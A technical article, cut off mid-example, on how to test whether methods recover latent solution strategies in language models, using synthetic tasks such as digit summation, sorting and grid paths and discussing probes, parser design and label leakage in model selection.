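# Evaluating whether models recover latent solution strategies on synthetic tasks

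## Solution strategies, traces and what it means to recover a strategy

A language model that solves problems step by step often has several routes to the same answer. Researchers studying latent strategy recovery test whether a method can separate these routes and attach each one to a variable that an experimenter can set. To check the result, the experimenter has to know in advance which route produced each solution, so the clearest tests use small artificial tasks, such as adding or sorting short lists of digits.

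Take the list 3, 7, 2, 8. Someone who adds from left to right gets the running totals 10, 12 and 20. Someone who adds in pairs gets 10 from the first pair, 10 from the second, and then 20. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, use this list to illustrate their benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule), and give each solution as three sums:

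| Step | Left-to-right | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| first | 3+7=10 | 3+7=10 |
| second | 10+2=12 | 2+8=10 |
| third | 12+8=20 | 10+10=20 |

Both procedures end in 20, so a test that checks only the final answer marks both correct. A model that always adds from left to right scores the same as one that switches between the two procedures. Evaluators can tell the two models apart only by their intermediate steps.

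### The terms

A *strategy* is a reusable procedure for solving a kind of problem. Left-to-right addition is a strategy because it works on any list of numbers, whereas the choice between a semicolon and a comma after each step is only formatting. A *trace* is the written sequence of steps from a problem to its answer. Each trace in a benchmark can have a *reference label*, the name of the strategy that generated it. When a model writes a new trace, a program called a parser can check the steps and assign it a label.

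The *base model* is the fixed language model whose strategies a method tries to separate. The method adds a *latent variable* z, an unobserved quantity that the adapted model draws before it writes a trace. z should select the strategy, but it may instead encode a *nuisance feature*, a property of the trace other than the strategy, such as its length or a format tag. A nuisance feature may predict the strategy or compete with it.

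Researchers use different conventions for how much two solutions must differ to count as different strategies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define a strategy in competition mathematics by the decisive reasoning move that gives a solution its form, and they exclude differences in computational order. Under their rule, the two ways of adding 3, 7, 2, 8 would probably count as one strategy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) instructs a language model judge to also count solutions as different when they share a general approach but differ in intermediate steps crucial to the solution, so a judge could well treat the two sums as different. A claim to have recovered "the strategies" is therefore always relative to a list that researchers drew up at a chosen level of detail.

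### A mixture with no variable for the strategy

A language model defines a response distribution, written p(y | x): the probability of each possible trace y given a problem x. Suppose a base model has learned from equal numbers of left-to-right and pairwise solutions. Given 3, 7, 2, 8, it writes each of the two traces about half the time. An observer who knows the strategies can write its distribution as a mixture:

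p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · p(y | x, s)

Here s runs over the strategies, p(s | x) is the share of strategy s on problem x, and p(y | x, s) is the probability of trace y given that strategy and problem.

The model has no separate variable for s that could be set to "pairwise" before it begins. It writes one token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of either) at a time, with probabilities that depend on the problem and the text so far. Both traces in the table start with the same text, 3+7=10. The next number is either 10 or 2, and it mostly determines the rest of the trace. The choice of strategy therefore lies in the probabilities of those two numbers.

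Altabaa and Lafferty want to add that missing control. They adapt the base model into a *router*, which maps a problem to a distribution over z, and a *generator*, which writes a trace given the problem and z. Changing z should change the strategy, but the output averaged over the router's choices of z should match the base model's.

A method recovers a strategy in the strict sense only if it turns the strategy into a variable that an experimenter can set on one problem and reuse on another. This is easy to confuse with showing that a model can produce several strategies, or that its strategy can be read from its internal activations. Both are weaker results, and each of the three needs its own kind of evidence.

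### Producing several strategies

Collecting a model's solutions and counting the distinct strategies is enough to show what it can produce. Yang and colleagues did this with 80 competition problems, for which human solvers on a community website had supplied 217 distinct strategies. Four frontier models from early 2026 answered 95 to 100% of the problems correctly when asked for a single solution. When asked for several distinct strategies, the most varied model gave 184 valid ones and the least varied gave 110. Each model answered each prompt only once, so these counts understate what the models can produce. On a subset of 20 problems, two further runs raised the number of distinct strategies across all four models from 144 to 177.

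A count of distinct strategies treats one that appears once in a hundred attempts the same as one that appears in half of them. *Entropy* accounts for how often each strategy appears. It measures, in bits, the uncertainty about which strategy a randomly drawn attempt uses, by the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each strategy's share of attempts. A model that uses left-to-right and pairwise addition equally often has a strategy entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip. If it adds from left to right nine times in ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. If it always adds from left to right, the entropy is 0, and no method can separate strategies because the model uses only one.

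In their benchmark, Altabaa and Lafferty draw the strategy for each example uniformly from three options, which gives an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options. This is a favourable starting point, because a natural model may use one approach most of the time and the others only rarely.

### Reading a strategy from activations

As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from these activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced it under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Training the probe doesn't change the network, and the probe's accuracy measures how well a weighted sum of the activations separates the labels.

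Suppose each trace yields just two activations. Two left-to-right traces give (2, 1) and (3, 1), and two pairwise traces give (1, 2) and (1, 4). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 1 and 2 for the left-to-right traces and −1 and −3 for the pairwise ones, so the sign identifies the strategy. A real probe uses thousands of activations and can fit chance patterns in its training examples, so it should be judged by its accuracy on traces it was not trained on.

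Altabaa and Lafferty trained probes of this kind on their base models before trying to separate the strategies. The probes could predict the reference label across much of the benchmark, especially at positions where the trace contained steps specific to one strategy. Success at those positions is not very surprising, because a human reader can also name the strategy once the text contains 10+2.

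A probe is more informative if it works before the steps appear. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a language model to take a small program and its output and find several digit strings that would produce that output. The model either derived the digits from the program's structure or guessed whole strings and checked them. In one version of the model, a probe could predict which it would do from the activations at the start of its reasoning, before it had written any analysis. In another version, trained on a broader mix of tasks, the prediction became significant only after the model had written out its analysis of the program.

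Guessing is more common on some programs than others, so a probe could score well merely by identifying the program. To control for this, Pang and Wang shuffled the strategy labels among traces that shared both program and test set, and compared the real probe with one trained on the shuffled labels. For the second version of the model, the shuffled baseline reached 76%, compared with the 50% expected from chance between two strategies. Information about the program, rather than the strategy, accounted for most of the real probe's accuracy above chance.

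High accuracy on a well-controlled probe shows that the label can be decoded from the activations, but does not show whether the model depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of networks, points out that activations can hold leftover information that later computation never uses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent either. Suppose two activations are (0, 0) or (1, 1) when the model adds left to right, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) when it adds pairwise. The two values fully determine the strategy, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four cases correctly.

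### Turning the strategy into a variable

A readable strategy is still not one that an experimenter can choose. For that, z has to affect what the model writes, and the standard measure of the effect is *conditional mutual information*:

I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the trace given only the problem. The term subtracted from it is the uncertainty that remains when z is also known. With two equally likely traces for 3, 7, 2, 8, the first term is 1 bit. If z determines the trace, no uncertainty remains, and z carries 1 bit. If the generator ignores z, the full bit remains, and z carries 0 bits. If z makes one trace nine times as likely as the other, 0.47 bits remain, and z carries 0.53 bits.

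Carrying a lot of information about the trace does not make z a strategy. Suppose the model writes each of the two sums in one of four layouts, with all eight combinations equally likely. The uncertainty about the trace is now 3 bits. A z that identifies the strategy carries 1 bit, and a z that identifies the layout carries 2. A method that only maximises information would therefore select the layout. Altabaa and Lafferty reach the same conclusion in their theoretical analysis, where a method can recover a length class or a formatting marker instead of the intended strategy if nothing else in the training objective prevents this.

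*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put a strategy number in front of each problem and rewarded a language model for traces that depended on the number. The numbers did come to control the traces, but in one model trained on school arithmetic problems, one value produced very long explanations and another produced chaotic, self-referential text. In a second model, notable behaviours included answering in Spanish, Chinese and programming syntax. In a much smaller network trained on arithmetic puzzles, the values came closer to representing strategies, and one stood for division and remainders. Shah and colleagues wanted varied attempts more than interpretable ones, so a change of language is not a failure by their standard, but it would be a failure to recover a strategy.

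Strategy recovery is for cases where nobody has told the method what the strategies are. A fair objection is that anyone who wants an algebraic or geometric solution can ask for it in the prompt, but that requires the user to know the strategy and have a name for it.

Intervening on activations falls somewhere between reading a model's strategy and setting it. In *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) grouped a model's activations into clusters, matched the clusters to passages of its written reasoning, and derived vectors from them that could be added back into the network. One vector was meant to induce nearest-neighbour search, which plans a tour by always going to the closest unvisited city. They also tested whether vectors taken from competition mathematics affected tour planning. Unlike a probe, this method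 changes what the model does. But each vector targets a single operation rather than a whole procedure, and adding it makes that operation more or less frequent without dividing the model's output into strategies with known shares.

Strict recovery requires more than any of these. Each value of z should produce the same strategy on every list, so a value that produces pairwise addition on 3, 7, 2, 8 should also produce it on 5, 1, 4, 6. A code whose meaning changes from list to list can still separate the strategies within each list, but this is a weaker result and should be named and measured separately. The adapted model should also keep using every strategy that the base model used, because a method that made every trace pairwise would be consistent across lists without having recovered anything.

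### Strategies in the text and strategies in the computation

So far the strategy has been a property of written steps, but some networks output only an answer. One example is a small network trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Two such networks can agree on every answer and still compute it differently. This internal computation is the network's *mechanism*. Because there are no written steps to parse, researchers have to examine the network's internals instead.

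Even a written trace may not show how a model reached its answer, since the model could print 12+8=20 after arriving at 20 in some other way. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, argues that studies of reasoning should by default examine the model's changing internal state rather than the text alone. It would treat a probe's success as a prediction until an intervention on the internal state confirms it. The labels in Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark describe the written text, so a perfect score would show that z controls which procedure the model writes out, but not what mechanism produces the writing.

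### Why the tasks are synthetic

Scoring a method requires knowing the true strategy behind each trace. For natural mathematics problems, someone has to judge what that strategy was. In the study by Yang and colleagues, two AI systems labelled the solutions and disagreed on 184 of 924 outputs, which human coders then settled. The labels also apply to one problem at a time, so "casework" on one problem need not mean the same as "casework" on the next. Such labels are suitable for counting strategies, but they can't be used to test whether a value of z keeps its meaning across problems.

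In a synthetic task, the experimenter's program picks a problem and a strategy, then writes the trace that the strategy produces. The strategy label is known from the start, so nobody has to infer it from the trace. Altabaa and Lafferty build six families of such tasks, withhold the labels during training, and use them for evaluation. Because the traces follow a rigid format, a parser can also label the new traces that the adapted model writes.

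An artificial task alone does not make strategy labels certain. Pang and Wang chose synthetic programs because the flexibility of real mathematics and code makes it hard to define clean categories, but their model learned by trial and error and wrote its reasoning in free form. They therefore needed a language model to judge which strategy each trace used, and its labels matched their own on 96 of 100 sampled traces. In Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark, the labels are certain because the generating program is known and the format is strict.

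Although the reference labels are certain, they cover only the strategies the experimenter listed, not every procedure that could solve the task. If a method groups the traces by another, equally real distinction, the benchmark will count the result as an error.

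## Building tasks that several strategies can solve

Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark comes from a program that builds each example in four steps. The program picks one of six task families, such as list summation or sorting, and draws a problem from it. It then picks one of the three strategies listed for that family, with equal probability, and writes the trace that this strategy produces on the problem. In symbols:

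T ~ Unif(task families), X ~ D_T, S ~ Unif(S_T), Y = Trace_T(X, S)

T is the family, D_T is the distribution of problems within it, S_T is its list of strategies, and Trace_T is the function that writes the trace. S becomes the reference label.

| Family | Problems | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| List summation | four digits, each from 0 to 9 | left-to-right; right-to-left; pairwise |
| Sorting | five digits, each from 0 to 9 | bubble sort; insertion sort; merge sort |
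| Grid paths | shortest paths on a 6 × 6 grid, using only moves right and down | right-first; down-first; alternating |
| Linear equations | ax + b = c, with a from 2 to 9, and solutions and offsets between −9 and 9 that keep every step in whole numbers | subtract-then-divide; divide-then-subtract; inverse operations |
| Base conversion | integers from 1 to 255, into base 2, 4, 8 or 16 | repeated division; via binary; decomposition |
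| Multidigit addition | two three-digit integers | right-to-left with carries; left-to-right partial sums; rounding |

Altabaa and Lafferty print two sample traces per family. The summation pair appeared in the previous section, and these are the other five pairs, with their steps side by side:

| Sort [5,2,8,1,4] | Bubble sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| first | [2,5,8,1,4] | [2,5,8,1,4] |
| second | [2,5,1,8,4] | [2,5,1,8,4] |
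| third | … | [1,2,5,8,4] |
| last | [1,2,4,5,8] | [1,2,4,5,8] |

| Go from (0,0) to (2,3) | Right-first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| first | R:(0,1) | R:(0,1) |
| second | R:(0,2) | D:(1,1) |
| third | R:(0,3) | R:(1,2) |
| fourth | D:(1,3) | D:(2,2) |
| last | D:(2,3) | R:(2,3) |

| Solve 3x+6=21 | Subtract-then-divide | Divide-then-subtract |
|---|---|---|
| first | 3x+6=21 | 3x+6=21 |
| second | 3x=15 | x+2=7 |
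| third | x=5 | x=7-2 |
| fourth | | x=5 |

| Write 45 in base 4 | Repeated division | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| first | DIV:45/4=11,r:1 | TERM:2×4^2=32 |
| second | DIV:11/4=2,r:3 | TERM:3×4^1=12 |
| third | DIV:2/4=0,r:2 | TERM:1×4^0=1 |
| last | OUT:231 | OUT:231 |

| Add 348+274 | With carries | Partial sums |
|---|---|---|
| first | d2:8+4+0=12->w2,c1 | p100:300+200=500 |
| second | d1:4+7+1=12->w2,c1 | p10:40+70=110 |
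| third | d0:3+2+1=6->w6,c0 | p1:8+4=12 |
| last | sum=622 | sum=500+110+12=622 |

Grid positions give the row first, then the column. In the addition trace, w marks the digit to write down and c marks the digit to carry.

Every strategy listed for a problem family should solve every problem in that family and reach the same answer. The strategies should occur equally often and leave different traces, but no incidental feature of a trace, such as its length or an opening keyword, should be enough to identify the strategy.

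### Problems that suit every strategy

The benchmark's answers give no information about the strategy, as required. The order of addition does not change a sum, and all three sorting algorithms produce the same list.

Other researchers have made a different design choice. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, built a dataset around Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They generated 500,000 search records with twelve strategies. Some were versions of depth-first search, which follows one option to its end before trying the next, and the others were versions of breadth-first search, which compares the options at one level before going deeper. Only about 57% of the records reached the target. Gandhi and colleagues kept the failures because they wanted a language model to learn from dead ends. In a test of strategy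 recovery, failures would be a problem because they would themselves be evidence about the strategy. Keeping only the successful records would not help much, since the strategies that succeed most often would then be over-represented.

Altabaa and Lafferty avoid this by including only problems that every strategy can solve. For linear equations, this means the offset must be divisible by the coefficient. The benchmark can include 3x+6=21, where dividing first gives x+2=7. It excludes 3x+7=22, where dividing first gives x+7/3=22/3, so anyone solving it by hand has a good reason to subtract first. If the offset b ranges from −9 to 9, only 36 of the 152 possible pairs of coefficient a and offset b qualify, or about 24%.

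Other task families have similar restrictions. Converting a number via binary is a shortcut because the bases 2, 4, 8 and 16 are all powers of two. For example, 45 is 101101 in binary, and grouping the digits in pairs gives 231 in base 4. This grouping doesn't work for base 3 or base 7. On the grid, the right-first strategy always works because there are no obstacles. A single wall could block it and leave only one other strategy that works.

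These exclusions remove problems that favour one strategy. The program also picks the strategy independently of the problem, so each strategy has probability 1/3 on every problem. A router can therefore do perfectly well within a family by ignoring the problem and choosing each strategy a third of the time. The benchmark can test whether z controls the strategy, but it hardly tests whether a router can learn which strategies suit which problems, an ability that would matter a great deal on natural problems.

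### Problems on which strategies coincide

The program always draws a strategy, but two strategies sometimes produce the same trace. This overlap is most serious on the grid. The following count assumes that every problem starts at the corner (0,0), as Altabaa and Lafferty's example does, and that the program draws the goal uniformly from the other 35 cells. It also assumes that the alternating strategy always moves right first, as in the example. Anyone using the benchmark should check these assumptions against its code.

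If the goal is (0,3), the only shortest path is three moves to the right, so all three strategies produce it. The same happens for every goal in the top row or the left column. If the goal is (3,1), right-first goes right once and then down three times. The alternating strategy goes right, then down, and then has only downward moves left, so it takes the same path.

| Position of the goal | Number of goals | Strategies that coincide |
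|---|---|---|
| in the start's row or column | 10 | all three |
| one column across, at least one row down | 5 | right-first and alternating |
| at least two columns across, at least one row down | 20 | none |

At least two strategies therefore coincide for 15 of the 35 goals, or 43%. When strategies produce the same path, nobody can tell from that path which of them the program drew. The best possible guesser would be right a third of the time on the first 10 goals, two thirds of the time on the next 5, and always on the remaining 20, for an overall accuracy of 76%. On average, a path gives about 1.04 bits of information about which strategy the program drew, compared with 1.58 bits if all three strategies were always distinguishable.

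The ties also conflict with an assumption of Altabaa and Lafferty's recovery theorems, that the problem and the finished trace together determine the strategy. On the 15 tied goals, the problem and trace do not determine which label the program drew. A parser can restore the assumption by always giving the same path the same label, but this makes the strategies less balanced. If the parser assigns each tie to the first matching strategy in the list, right-first accounts for 57% of the paths, down-first for 24% and alternating for 19%.

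List summation has far fewer ties, and their number depends on the order in which the program writes the operands. Suppose right-to-left addition of 3, 7, 2, 8 starts with 8+2=10 and continues with 10+7=17. With this order, it writes the same text as left-to-right addition whenever the list is a palindrome, such as 3, 7, 7, 3. Of the 10,000 possible lists, 100 (1%) are palindromes. If right-to-left addition instead keeps the numbers in their original order and starts with 2+8=10, only the list 0, 0, 0, 0 produces a tie.

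In the sorting task, the printed bubble sort trace skips the comparison between 5 and 8, which are already in order, so the traces seem to record a state only when the list changes. If all three algorithms follow that rule, they produce the same trace for any list that is already sorted or needs only one swap between neighbours. For five digits drawn independently, such lists make up about 7% of the total, and a few other lists must also produce ties.

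Some strategies can also become the same procedure while their traces still look different. When b is 0 in a linear equation, there is nothing to subtract, so subtracting first and dividing first both reduce to a single division. When the target base is 2, converting "via binary" is the same as converting directly. Altabaa and Lafferty print no trace for the inverse-operations strategy on equations. If it undoes the addition and then the multiplication, as its name suggests, it is subtract-then-divide in another notation, and the family may have two strategies rather than three.

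### Where a trace first shows its strategy

Until two traces differ, a model's output fits both strategies. The position of the first difference matters because that is where z has to determine which strategy the model follows.

On 3, 7, 2, 8, left-to-right and pairwise addition first differ at the start of the second step. On 3, 4, 7, 2, both start the second step with 7, because 3+4 equals the third number, so they first differ one number later. On the grid, down-first differs from the other two strategies at the first move, and right-first usually differs from alternating at the second.

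The printed bubble sort and merge sort traces share their first two states. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbours that are out of order, so it swaps 5 with 2 and then 8 with 1. Merge sort combines short sorted runs into longer ones, and its first two runs are these same pairs. The traces first differ at the third state, where bubble sort moves 8 past 4 and merge sort combines the two pairs into 1, 2, 5, 8.

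The amount of detail the program records also affects where the algorithms' traces first differ. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), which turns the traces of textbook algorithms into text, prints one state of an insertion sort for each number moved into place. Recorded this way, insertion sort on [5,2,8,1,4] would go directly from [2,5,8,1,4] to [1,2,5,8,4] and differ from both other algorithms at its second change. If the program recorded every swap instead, all three algorithms would share their first two states. CLRS-Text also puts the algorithm's name at the start of the prompt, so there is no hidden strategy for a model to recover.

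In base conversion and multidigit addition, the printed traces differ from the first characters. Repeated division opens with DIV and decomposition with TERM, while addition with carries opens with d2 and partial sums with p100. If the third strategy in each family also has its own opening tag, the first few characters identify the strategy. A model that has written DIV can then continue with repeated division by reading its own output, without further information from z.

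This makes success in these two families hard to interpret. A z that stands for "repeated division" and a z that stands for "start with the letters DIV" produce identical traces on every problem, so any score computed from those traces is the same for both. Altabaa and Lafferty's training method puts extra weight on the parts of a trace that the base model predicts least well, and in these families that should mainly be the opening tag.

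For someone who only wants to control the model, it may not matter whether z encodes the procedure or only its tag, because setting z still leads to repeated division on every number. But a z that encodes only the tag might have no effect in a model that writes the same procedure without a tag. Success on sums and grid paths is better evidence that a method has found a procedure, because every strategy for those tasks uses the same symbols.

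Trace length can also reveal the strategy in some families. Every path to a given goal has the same number of moves, and every sum takes three steps, so length cannot identify the strategy there. In the printed equation traces, however, subtract-then-divide takes three entries and divide-then-subtract takes four. The extra entry, x=7-2, comes only from the layout, because the other trace could also have included 3x=21-6. The difference in sorting is less artificial. Bubble sort makes six changes to [5,2,8,1,4], while merge sort on five numbers, written in the printed style, never makes more than four.

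The benchmark does not test whether a method can separate strategies from other kinds of variation, which is a large part of the difficulty in ordinary text. Many of its features predict the strategy, but once the problem is known, almost nothing except the strategy varies. Trace_T has no random input, so the problem and the strategy together determine every character. Each problem therefore has at most three traces, and the remaining uncertainty about the trace is at most 1.58 bits, all of which concerns the strategy. A method that simply made z as informative as possible would separate the strategies within each problem, because there is no choice of layout or wording for z to encode instead. The only exception is the base model's occasional errors.

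Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown records come closer to a neutral format. All twelve strategies use the same phrases for exploring an operation, generating a node and moving to a node. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reuses this format and prints a depth-first search that tries to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search computes 2×5=10, which leaves 3 and 10, and immediately combines those two numbers. When that fails, it returns to the start, tries 2×3=6, fails again, and then reaches the target through 2+3=5 and 5+5=10. A breadth-first search that keeps several branches would list the alternatives to 2×5 before combining the remaining numbers. Both searches would use the same words, so a reader has to follow the order of the steps to identify the strategy.

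### Checking and labelling new traces

Each family has its own parser to label the traces that the adapted model writes. Since each strategy writes exactly one trace per problem, the simplest parser would generate all three reference traces and look for an exact match. A more tolerant one would check each step and then compare the order of the steps with each strategy. The two could disagree even on 3, 7, 2, 8:

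| Trace | Valid? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3+7=10; 2+8=10; 10+10=20 | yes | pairwise |
| 3+7=10; 10+2=12; 12+8=21 | no | none |
| 7+3=10; 10+2=12; 12+8=20 | yes | left-to-right if the parser ignores the order of operands, otherwise none |
| 3+7=10; 10+8=18; 18+2=20 | yes | none, because the strategy is not on the list |

A parser has to check the steps as well as the answer, because models often give correct answers after faulty steps. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to solve mazes by writing out a run of A\*, a search algorithm that repeatedly expands the cell with the lowest estimated total path cost. Their checker replays each trace and flags errors such as exploring a wall, jumping to a non-adjacent cell, or ending with a route that does not follow from the search. On new mazes of the type used in training, 97.7% of one model's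 correct routes came with a valid trace, and 81.1% of another's. In a separate test, the share fell from 87.9% on problems of the usual length to 51.8% on the longest ones. A model trained on traces from other mazes found a correct route on 83.3% of problems, slightly more than the 79.9% for the model trained on the right traces, although none of its traces was valid.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends explicit, mechanical checks of this kind over judging whether a trace looks plausible. A synthetic task with a strict format makes such checks easy.

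Validity alone does not identify a strategy. Valmeekam and colleagues list seven kinds of error, but expanding a cell before another with a lower estimated cost is not one of them. Judging by that list, a search could visit cells in an order that A\* would never choose and still pass as valid. A parser for strategies also needs to compare the order of the steps with each candidate procedure.

A parser needs a rule for labeling paths that match more than one strategy, and Altabaa and Lafferty's description of theirs does not give one. The choice of rule can change the results considerably. For example, an adapted model might follow one grid strategy without error for each of three values of z. A parser that assigns ties to the first matching strategy would still label many of the model's down-first and alternating paths as right-first. If an evaluator used the same z on two randomly drawn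 goals, the two labels would agree only about 70% of the time on average, even though the model followed the same strategy both times.

A lenient rule creates the opposite error. If the parser counted two paths as agreeing whenever at least one strategy could have produced both, the perfect model would score 100%. But a goal in the top row or left column is compatible with all three strategies, and about 49% of random pairs of goals include at least one such goal. Those pairs would count as agreement whatever effect z had.

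Another difficulty is that the benchmark does not list every valid procedure. There are 18 ways to add four numbers two at a time, counting the order of the steps, and the benchmark lists three. A goal at (2,3) has 10 shortest paths, three of which are listed. Altabaa and Lafferty's measure of whether the adapted model preserves the base model's behaviour counts only valid traces that follow a listed strategy. A model that went right twice, then down, right and down would reach the goal by a shortest path but still score lower.

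A trained model can blend the procedures it has learned, though traces that match none of them may be rare if it was trained on only three. Gandhi and colleagues compared their model's searches with each of the twelve strategies in the training data. They measured overlap as the number of states two searches shared, divided by the number in the longer search. The closest match was a depth-first strategy, at 0.57, and the most distant was a breadth-first strategy, at 0.27. Their model did not seem to rely mainly on any single strategy.

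Overlap scores like these are useful when exact matching fails, but they are too coarse to replace it. For example, when sorting [5,2,8,1,4], bubble sort passes through six states and shares three of them with merge sort (the first two and the final sorted list). The overlap is therefore 0.5, although the algorithms are plainly different.

### Making the tasks harder to solve by accident

Neutral formatting is the most direct remedy for the tags. Both printed procedures for writing 45 in base 4 can use a single kind of step, which divides one number by another and records the remainder:

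| Step | Repeated division | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| first | 45=11×4+1 | 45=2×16+13 |
| second | 11=2×4+3 | 13=3×4+1 |
| third | 2=0×4+2 | 1=1×1+0 |

Repeated division gives the digits 2, 3, 1 as remainders, read from the bottom up, while decomposition gives them as multipliers, read from the top down. The two traces now have the same number of steps and use the same symbols. They still differ at the number after the first equals sign, but that number comes from the calculation and changes with the problem. A z can therefore no longer select one procedure across many numbers by producing one fixed keyword.

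The program could also write each strategy in several styles, choosing the style independently of the strategy. For example, half of the repeated-division traces and half of the decomposition traces might carry a tag. An evaluator could then check whether a value of z that leads to repeated division in tagged traces also does so in untagged ones. Fixed templates are safer here than free rewriting by a language model because a parser can undo a template exactly, so the labels stay certain.

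The benchmark currently lacks features that compete with the strategy, and planted nuisance features would provide them. Suppose the program separates the steps of each trace with one of four symbols, chosen at random. Like the four layouts in the previous section, the separator carries 2 bits, more than the strategy's 1.58, so a method that only maximises information would pick the separator. The program can record both choices, so an evaluator can measure how much information z carries about each. Varying the number of possible separators would show how much nuisance information the method can tolerate.

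When several strategies produce the same trace, the parser should return all of them, so a path along the top row would get all three labels. Evaluators could then report the share of ambiguous traces and compute the main score only on problems where the strategies produce different traces. On the grid, these are the 20 goals at least two columns across and one row down. Dropping the other goals loses little, since they can't show whether a method has separated all three strategies. Valid traces that match no listed strategy should have their own category, separate from wrong traces.

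A second set of equations could also include problems that don't suit every strategy equally well, such as 3x+7=22. The program would choose subtract-then-divide more often when dividing first would produce fractions, and a good router would have to learn that preference. But features of the problem would then predict the strategy, so we would still need the balanced set to check what z means.

Task builders can test any design before training a latent variable model. They can fit one simple classifier to the first few characters of each trace and another to its length, then measure how often each predicts the reference label. If the opening characters alone identify the strategy in every base conversion trace, a perfect score in that family is no evidence that a method has found anything beyond those characters.

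## Keeping strategy labels out of training and model selection

A test of strategy recovery is fair only if the method has no access to labels showing which strategy produced each trace. To keep these labels out of training, Altabaa and Lafferty first train a base model on a mixture of strategies, then train the router and generator to separate that mixture using only traces the base model generated.

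### The two stages

1. The benchmark program writes problems and traces, and a language model trains on them until it imitates the mixture. Altabaa and Lafferty start either from Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, or from a network with random weights.
2. They freeze the result, which becomes the base model.
3. They draw problems and have the frozen model write a trace for each one.
4. They make two trainable copies of the base model. One becomes the router and generator. The other becomes the *encoder*, which reads a problem together with its finished trace and infers a value of z. The generator then learns to reproduce the trace from the problem and that z, while the router learns to predict z from the problem alone.
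5. After training they set the encoder aside. The router draws z for a problem, the generator writes a trace, and the parser labels it.

The third step separates the labels from the training data. For the original examples, the program sampled a strategy and could record it. When the base model writes 3+7=10; 2+8=10; 10+10=20, no program has sampled a strategy, so the trace has no label until a parser assigns one.

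Resampling also means that the method has to match the base model's behavior, including its mistakes. If the base model ended up adding in pairs 40% of the time instead of a third, the adapted model should also do so 40% of the time.

The base model has trained on equal shares of three known strategies per family, and an evaluator can parse a sample of its traces to confirm that it still uses all three. A method's failure therefore can't be explained by the base model only ever having had one strategy. But because Altabaa and Lafferty put the strategies there, success shows that a method can separate a mixture known to exist. It doesn't show whether an ordinary language model contains a comparable mixture.

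### How label information can still get in

Although the training loss contains no labels, label information can still influence a result through the choices that people make around the training.

One such choice is the number of values that z can take. With the four random separators proposed in the previous section, a method that only maximises information picks the separator over the strategy only if z can take four values. With three values, z must merge two of the separators and carries only 1.5 bits, so the method picks the strategy, though other even three-way groupings of the traces would tie with it. An experimenter who sets the number to three because there are three strategies has given the method a useful hint. Altabaa and Lafferty avoid this in their runs on pretrained models, where z consists of 64 continuous numbers. Their theory does assume that z has a fixed number of values,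 and the strategy labels also come from that z.

Balanced sampling is another hint, because natural solutions must be labelled before anyone can balance them by strategy. With shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, the strategy carries only 0.88 bits, compared with 1.58 for three equal shares, and a method loses little by ignoring the rarest strategy. Settings that work on the balanced mixture may not work on the uneven one. Format tags, such as the DIV that opens every repeated-division trace, also partly separate the strategies before the method is applied.

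Labels can also be used after training, to work out what each part of z means. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for data such as video, automates this step by using labels to match parts of a trained model's latent space to known factors. This raised one model's scores on two tasks from 0.69 to 0.70 and from 0.67 to 0.71, without retraining. Altabaa and Lafferty's main measure doesn't require matching z to a strategy beforehand, because it reuses one z on two problems and checks whether the two traces have the same label.

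Strategy labels most often leak into an experiment through model selection. An experimenter trains several models with different settings, scores them all against the labels, and reports the best. Using the recovery score to decide when to stop training has the same effect. With three settings and 20 saved checkpoints per setting, the experimenter is choosing among 60 models.

### What Altabaa and Lafferty selected

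For each class of method, Altabaa and Lafferty report the best run over several values of β, a weight that controls how heavily training penalises the encoder for inferring a z to which the router assigns low probability given only the problem. They list the settings for the sweep but do not say how they chose the best run. They may have used the recovery score, the share of valid traces, a combination of the two, or a quantity that needs no labels. If they used the recovery score, label information entered model selection. They mention an "oracle selection criterion" among the limitations of their theory, but this seems to mean the mathematical rule for which encoder minimises the loss, not a rule for choosing runs.

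The training loss itself would be a poor way to choose β. It has the form

loss = reconstruction error + β × penalty

and the penalty is never negative. Take a single model with a reconstruction error of 0.4 and a penalty of 2. Its loss is 2.4 at β = 1, 0.6 at β = 0.1 and 0.42 at β = 0.01, although the model is the same each time. Choosing the lowest loss would therefore favour the smallest β regardless of whether z had anything to do with strategies.

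Model selection probably does not explain the result of Altabaa and Lafferty's main comparison, whichever selection rule they used. In their experiments on randomly initialised models, the standard training objective did poorly at every β, so a different β would not have made it perform well. Selection could have a larger effect on the exact scores and on the ranking of the methods that worked.

Those experiments also ran each combination of settings only once. There were 504 runs, covering seven training settings (each family alone, plus all six together), twelve versions of the reconstruction error, three values of β and two schedules for β (7 × 12 × 3 × 2 = 504). The grid therefore can't show how much a score would change with a different *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of examples.

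### How taking the best run inflates a score

Suppose a method's recovery score depends only on luck, not on β. Each run scores 50, 60 or 70% with equal probability, so the method's average score is 60%.

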